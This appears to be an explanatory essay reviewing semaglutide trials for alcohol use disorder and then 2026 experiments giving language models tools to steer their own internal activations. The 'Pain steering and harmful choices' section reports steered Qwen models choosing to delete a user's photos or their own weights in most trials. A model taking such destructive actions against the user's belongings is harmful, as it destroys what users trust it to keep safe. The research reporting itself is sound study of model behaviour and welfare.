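*Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes the exenatide trial, which lost more than half its participants. An exploratory analysis suggested that the drug helped those with obesity, and Klausen and colleagues then recruited only patients with obesity for their semaglutide trial.

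Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down. Before treatment and again near its end, they offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes, then drink as much as they liked over two hours, up to a safe limit. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less, but the drug did not affect how long people waited.

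Everyday drinking followed a similar pattern: people on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days. The drug therefore seems to affect how much people drink once they start more than whether they start. This resembles feeling full sooner, and Hendershot and colleagues suggest that satiety may play a part. The results also show that the drug can weaken the drive to drink in people who had not set out to weaken it.

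The trial by Klausen and colleagues tested a higher dose for longer, and all participants also received therapy. They started with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30, meaning days with at least 60 grams of alcohol for men or 48 for women. By the end, that number had fallen by about 12 with semaglutide and 8 with placebo. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

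A blood test supports the difference between the groups but raises doubts about the size of the improvement in each. Phosphatidylethanol, a substance that forms in the body after drinking alcohol, fell by 0.24 units with semaglutide. It did not change with placebo, although participants in that group reported drinking 46% less. They may have overstated the reduction. They may also have cut down before their first blood test, since the researchers used the heaviest 30 of the previous 40 days as the baseline for drinking.

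Comparisons with older drugs are uncertain too. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports that doctors would need to treat 4.3 patients with semaglutide for one extra patient to improve by two risk levels, compared with 7 or more for approved medications. But the confidence interval for 4.3 is 2.3 to 30, so semaglutide could be better or much worse than those medications.

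AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) covers Schacht and colleagues' trial of semaglutide tablets. The drug did not meet the trial's main goal of reducing craving when participants encountered alcohol cues in a clinic, but it did reduce craving in daily life and the number of heavy drinking days. The two groups did not differ significantly in weight change, which suggests that semaglutide can reduce drinking without much weight loss. In the larger trial, however, people who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Schacht and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to people who drink for "relief" rather than "reward", according to Psychiatric News' *oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption*.

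In all these trials, participants may have guessed which treatment they were getting. In the full-dose trial, 57% of people on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% on placebo. Five people in the placebo group left because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. Nausea probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in drinking, because the nausea was mostly temporary and the reduction lasted.

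It is also unclear how many drives the drug weakens. Smoking fell in the 2025 trial, which had only 13 smokers, but not in the full-dose trial, which had 31. In the trial of tablets, participants who used cannabis used it less. A general loss of pleasure would be a serious harm, but people in the full-dose trial rated their psychological health slightly higher with semaglutide than with placebo.

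### What happens when people stop

*Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss* cites a study in which 53.6% of patients had stopped taking the drugs within one year and 72.2% within two. Those figures probably overstate how many stopped permanently. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* notes that some people who appear to have stopped may have restarted or switched to another drug.

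The clearest evidence on what happens next comes from SURMOUNT-4, a trial that *Beyond efficacy* summarises. All 670 participants first took tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, and lost an average of 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend the next year on either tirzepatide or a placebo.

| | Continued the drug | Switched to placebo |
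|---|---|---|
| Average change in weight over the year | −5.5% | +14% |
| Kept at least 80% of their earlier weight loss | 89.5% | 16.6% |

Because the people who stopped were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to less motivated people giving up. The difference suggests that the drug reduces appetite while people take it but does not permanently lower the weight the body defends. However, weight is only an indirect measure of appetite, since people also burn less energy after they lose weight.

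For alcohol, even indirect evidence is scarce. Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after the 26 weeks of treatment, so their trial can't show whether the drive to drink also returns.

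## Language models given controls over their own internal states

In 2026, researchers gave language models a control somewhat like the patients' stimulators. The model writes a short command, and software changes the model's internal activity while it writes its next words. The researchers could run each test hundreds of times, swap the control for a dummy, or change the internal activity while keeping every visible word the same.

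### How a steering vector works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to these activations to strengthen or weaken a trait or state. To find one, they compare the activations that different kinds of text produce. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at the AI company Anthropic with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

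1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate".
2. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across the different emotions.
3. They removed the patterns that vary most in emotionally neutral text, since those probably reflect something other than emotion.

Steering adds the resulting vector at one or more layers:

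new activations = old activations + dose × vector

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in calm stories and (1, 1) overall. The vector for calm would be (2, 0), and a dose of 0.5 would turn activations of (4, 5) into (5, 5). A negative dose would lower the first number.

Steering can affect a model even after the steering stops. The model stores some of its calculations on earlier tokens in a cache and uses them when it writes later ones, so the effects of past steering can persist even if the text shows no sign of them.

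Researchers give a model this control by describing a tool in its instructions. When the model writes a call that names a vector and a dose, the software applies the vector at that dose as the model generates the text that follows. The model then does a task at the base level and chooses its own state at the meta level. Because the same network does both, each dose also affects how the model chooses the next one.

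A model may call the steering tool because it prefers the state the tool produces. It may also be imitating human stories about drugs, or using the tool just because it is there. Or the steering may have damaged its ability to choose.

### Forty vectors and a placebo

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026) gave 40 vectors to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The vectors covered emotions, mental states such as "focused", real drugs and drugs from novels. For most of them, Claude wrote about 150 stories whose narrator was in that state. Black and Bloom ran most of the experiments in two or three days at the UK AI Security Institute, and warn that some of the work is rough.

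In free play, the models could take any vector they liked and use a second tool to clear the effects. Both models chose "creative", "focused" and "curious" each about twice as often as any other vector. A model has to make its first choice from the names alone, so these preferences may reflect the words more than the states.

In a placebo version, the tools did nothing, but Qwen3-32B still sometimes wrote as if it were intoxicated. This is direct evidence of imitation, so a model that describes a drug's effects may only be writing what people usually write after taking the drug.

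Real steering did, however, change which vectors Qwen3-8B chose. The share of negative vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated", was about three times as high as on placebo. The larger model showed no clear difference. Black and Bloom suggest that Qwen3-8B may have preferred these states or may have been testing whether one vector cancelled another. Steering may also have made its writing gloomier, so that vectors with gloomy names seemed to fit. The unaltered model rarely chose these vectors, so its preferences give little support to the altered model's choices.

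In the early runs, models often took doses of steering so large that they got stuck repeating themselves and could no longer call the tool for clearing it. Black and Bloom added a monitor that cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time.

### Self-steering during work

In about 1,000 runs on school mathematics problems, the models used the steering tools only when their instructions required it. When steering was required, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at 82% to 84%. Both mostly chose the vectors named "focused" or "creative", so a promising name did not mean that a vector improved their work.

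Black and Bloom then had a simulated user reject every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B now steered itself in up to 68% of runs, depending mostly on the user's tone. The rate was around 10% when the user was neutral or aggressive and close to 70% when the user was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B's rate stayed below 10% throughout.

Failure alone doesn't explain the difference, because the user rejected every answer in all the versions. Damage from steering doesn't explain it either, because the first call in each run came before any steering. Qwen3-8B may have expected relief or followed a familiar script in which someone who is mocked reaches for a drink.

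The model's second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it almost never chose in free play. Black and Bloom suggest that the vector might work as an off switch for a model under pressure. But the model had far fewer options in this task, and it seldom explained its choices. Shuffling the names among the vectors would show whether the model was choosing vectors by their names or their effects.

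### Removing a state that someone else imposed

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran a test without informative names. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Their vector is the average activation for 224 passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief or serenity, minus the average for 224 about distress, frustration, weariness or dread. A negative dose pushes the model towards the second group.

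They tested self-steering on one model, OLMo-2-32B, in 200 conversations for each condition:

1. The model wrote two replies without steering.
2. It learned that an "adjustment" was now active, but not what the adjustment did, and wrote two replies under steering.
3. The researchers cleared the steering and offered two tools, one to apply the adjustment to its next reply and one to clear it.
4. In each of eight rounds, they asked the model how things were going and let it use the tools. The first round was unsteered. From the second round on, the steering came back unless the model overrode it.

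| Steering imposed | Share of steered turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Random direction of the same size | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

A habit of pressing reset or a general dislike of disturbance would have produced similar reset rates in every row. The model's reset rate varied with the kind and strength of steering, which supports the interpretation that it was acting on a preference. But the model left full-strength negative steering in place on about two thirds of turns.

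The model rarely used positive steering. In the first round, it applied the positive vector to itself in 27 conversations (13.5%), compared with 20 (10%) when the researchers had imposed no steering beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that had learned what the tool did and was trying to maximize the positive state would have applied the vector in nearly every conversation.

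The model was steered when it chose whether to remove the steering, but unsteered when it chose whether to self-administer it again, though it could see its earlier replies. Avoiding a bad state may therefore be easier to detect in this design than seeking a good one.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, Williams (2026) notes that people in pain act both on the world, by letting go of a hot pan, and on their own state, by taking a painkiller. A model that ends an unpleasant conversation may simply object to its topic. Removal matters because clearing a vector while the conversation continues is much closer to taking a painkiller. None of the three main studies in the review tested actions aimed at the model's own state.

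But the model may have been reacting to its own words. Negative steering makes its replies gloomier, and pressing reset is an ordinary thing to do after writing that something is wrong. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the hidden state.

They did separate the two in another experiment. The model first described two imaginary places with meaningless names, without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one place. They turned the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue. All the visible text was identical across conditions, but the model favoured the steered place after positive steering and avoided it after negative steering, more so at higher doses. Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect.

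The effect was nearly absent in OLMo before it was trained as an assistant. It emerged mainly during a training stage called direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. During this stage, the model may have learned to link representations of pleasant things with the answers it should give. Berg and Kaiser reply that rewards teach animals in much the same way, and that nobody takes this as evidence that animals don't care about their states.

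Another result fits less well with the idea that the model was avoiding a state of its own. When the steered passages described a visit by someone called Maya, the model's choice shifted about as much as when they described its own visit. Its prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either place, would choose also changed. The steering seems to have made the model treat the place itself as good or bad, whoever was choosing.

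### Pain steering and harmful choices

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a different pattern. They built a vector for pain by contrasting sentences about injury, grief, humiliation and similar experiences with sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop replying that an AI doesn't feel pain, then steered them with the vector and asked them to press one of two buttons.

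In one version, the first button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's poems and photos of their children, while the second did nothing. The model with 32 billion parameters pressed the first button in 55% of trials, compared with 15% under random steering and 0% without steering. On its own, this result resembles an animal giving up a lot to get a painkiller.

Three controls count against that interpretation:

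- When the button offered no relief and only deleted the poems and photos, the steered model chose it more often, in 75% of trials.
- When relief harmed nobody, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one, 56% against 86%.
- The steered model was more likely to press the same button again if the steering stayed on than if the first press had ended it. But this difference was nearly as large under random steering, 52 points against 58, so it wasn't specific to pain.

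The table shows how often the same model chose the harmful option when neither button promised relief.

| Harmful option and alternative | No steering | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
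| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

The steered model chose the more harmful of two deletions 94% of the time. Noise from steering can't explain this, because noise moves choices towards 50%, as a higher temperature does for a softmax agent. The steered model also answered factual questions as well as before, with 138 of 200 correct compared with 137, so any damage was selective.

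When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as both answers on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The steering seems to have pulled its answers towards the harmful button regardless of the question, so it doesn't follow that the model wanted to cause harm.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain steering disrupts how the model avoids harm more than it prompts escape. They compare this with animals that stop trying to get away after inescapable shocks, but they have not tested the comparison. The effect also depends on a narrow range of doses. At half the dose, most choices stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the dose, the model deleted the photos in 40% of trials when the delete button came first and 71% when it came second.

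A replication by Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, supports the comparison with the lamp. Even without the fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos in 80% of trials under pain and 29% under sadness. The version with relief replicated less well. In that version, the same model deleted the photos in 92% of trials when that option came first but only 16% when it came second. Sadness also had a larger overall effect than pain.

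Tagliabue and colleagues also repeated Berg and Kaiser's removal test on OLMo with the pain vector. The model cleared this vector on 2% to 5% of steered turns and random directions on 7% to 9%. A vector for general unpleasantness had made the same model press reset more often than random steering did, although those results came from separate runs. Two vectors that both seem negative to a person can therefore affect behaviour differently.

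### Whether models know their own settings

An agent can adjust its own state deliberately only if it can tell what state it is in. Black and Bloom tested whether a model can do this by steering it while it read a conversation with its own replies blanked out. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which of ten vectors they had used. The text contained no clues, so any information about the vector had to come from the model's cache.

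Guessing would give the right answer a probability of 10%. The cached traces of steering raised that probability by 14.3 points for Qwen3-32B and 8.2 points for Qwen3-8B. The larger model did better after reading a short essay arguing that language models can introspect. Even then, it gave the right answer a probability of only about 25%, and it did no better than chance on some vectors.

Ferrara asked a more open question. Llama and Qwen models did neutral tasks while steered with a pain, sadness, fear or random direction, then reported whether anything had changed and what. They could answer "nothing". Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. At the highest dose, with one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-8B named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 when it could see only its own altered text. Keeping the steering on during the question made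 little difference. At about the dose used in the button task, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

A simple classifier could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy by reading the activations just before the report, so the information was present. After some extra training, models made no errors reporting the states they had trained on, but they got new states almost entirely wrong, so they had not learned a general skill. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B had trained on pain but not sadness, it always reported sadness as pain.

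The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Black and Bloom measured probabilities and did not let the models answer "nothing". Both choices make weak knowledge easier to detect. Their models also identified positive vectors better than negative ones. When Ferrara looked at probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B showed traces of joy, calm and topics such as the ocean, but not of pain or sadness.

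In an April 2026 experiment that Black and Bloom acknowledge as similar to theirs, Sauers and colleagues gave Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, unlimited use of a tool that immediately steered one of its own internal features. They then asked it to rate the state it had chosen, comparing how it felt with and without steering on a scale from 0 to 100 and ignoring the emotional content of the text. According to Berg and Kaiser, Sauers and colleagues found that brief steering could leave emotion-related traces hundreds of tokens later. But a rating doesn't show whether the model wants the state, and Ferrara found that a model's reports can be a poor guide to its actual state.

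A language model has no direct access to its sampling temperature, and the same problem arises for a motivational setting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked an early version of Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature. It usually denied having one, so they told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

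Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a minimal sense, because the temperature caused the style of the sentence, which led to the answer. They didn't measure how often Gemini was right, and some of its answers were wrong. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same judgement, so Gemini had no special access to its own state.

Ferrara's models had similar evidence but rarely used it. An unsteered model that read answers written under a high dose of pain steering recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. When the models that wrote these answers saw them and had to report on themselves, they named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials. Gemini may have done better because it was instructed to inspect its own sentence first.

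An agent can tune a setting it can't describe. The temperature head in IntroLLM learned to do this from an outside score. Self-knowledge matters more when the agent has to judge a change without such a score.

### Emotion vectors and the strength of drives

Raising the weight of an agent's drive for food makes it favour the actions that yield the most food. An emotion vector works differently, because it adds the same pattern to the activations whatever options are available. If that pattern raised the value of every action equally, the agent's choices would not change.

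Researchers can shift a model's preference for one option by applying a steering vector only while the model reads about that option. Sofroniew and colleagues did this while Claude chose between pairs of activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the rating scale used in chess, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally preferred one from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. The steered activities were of many kinds, so the vector worked more like a bonus attached to an option than like a stronger desire for one kind of outcome.

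Researchers would have to measure trade-offs to show that a vector controls the strength of a drive. As more of the vector is added, the model should give up more to get one kind of outcome, and it should behave normally when that outcome isn't available. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues that comes closer to this. They found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task, and adding it made Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. But they found no such effect in a larger Qwen model, and removing the direction from Gemma hardly changed its ordinary choices.

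### Whose state it is, and whether anything is felt

A model could also represent an unpleasant state without being in one. An actor playing an injured character has to keep track of the character's pain but isn't hurt. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion representations for itself, its users and characters in stories.

Pain may be different, because Tagliabue and colleagues found that their pain vector was more active when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering. But the two kinds of conversation also differed in content. When Ferrara used identical insults and threats for each target, the vector responded most to harm aimed at the model in only some early and middle layers. In later layers, it mostly responded more to harm aimed at other people. Even a response specific to harm aimed at the model could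 belong to the assistant character it plays rather than to the model itself.

None of these experiments shows whether the models feel anything. Berg and Kaiser doubt that any behavioural result could, because a system might behave just like a creature in an unpleasant state without experiencing anything. The models' own statements don't show it either. OLMo sometimes denied having personal experiences in the same reply in which it cleared negative steering, and it may have learned to do so in training.

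In Black and Bloom's early runs, a vector for desperation made models write as if they were confused, helpless and scared. Black and Bloom are very uncertain whether this matters morally, but they changed most of their experiments to steer a model only if it asked. They suggest that future experiments also give models a way to end the session.
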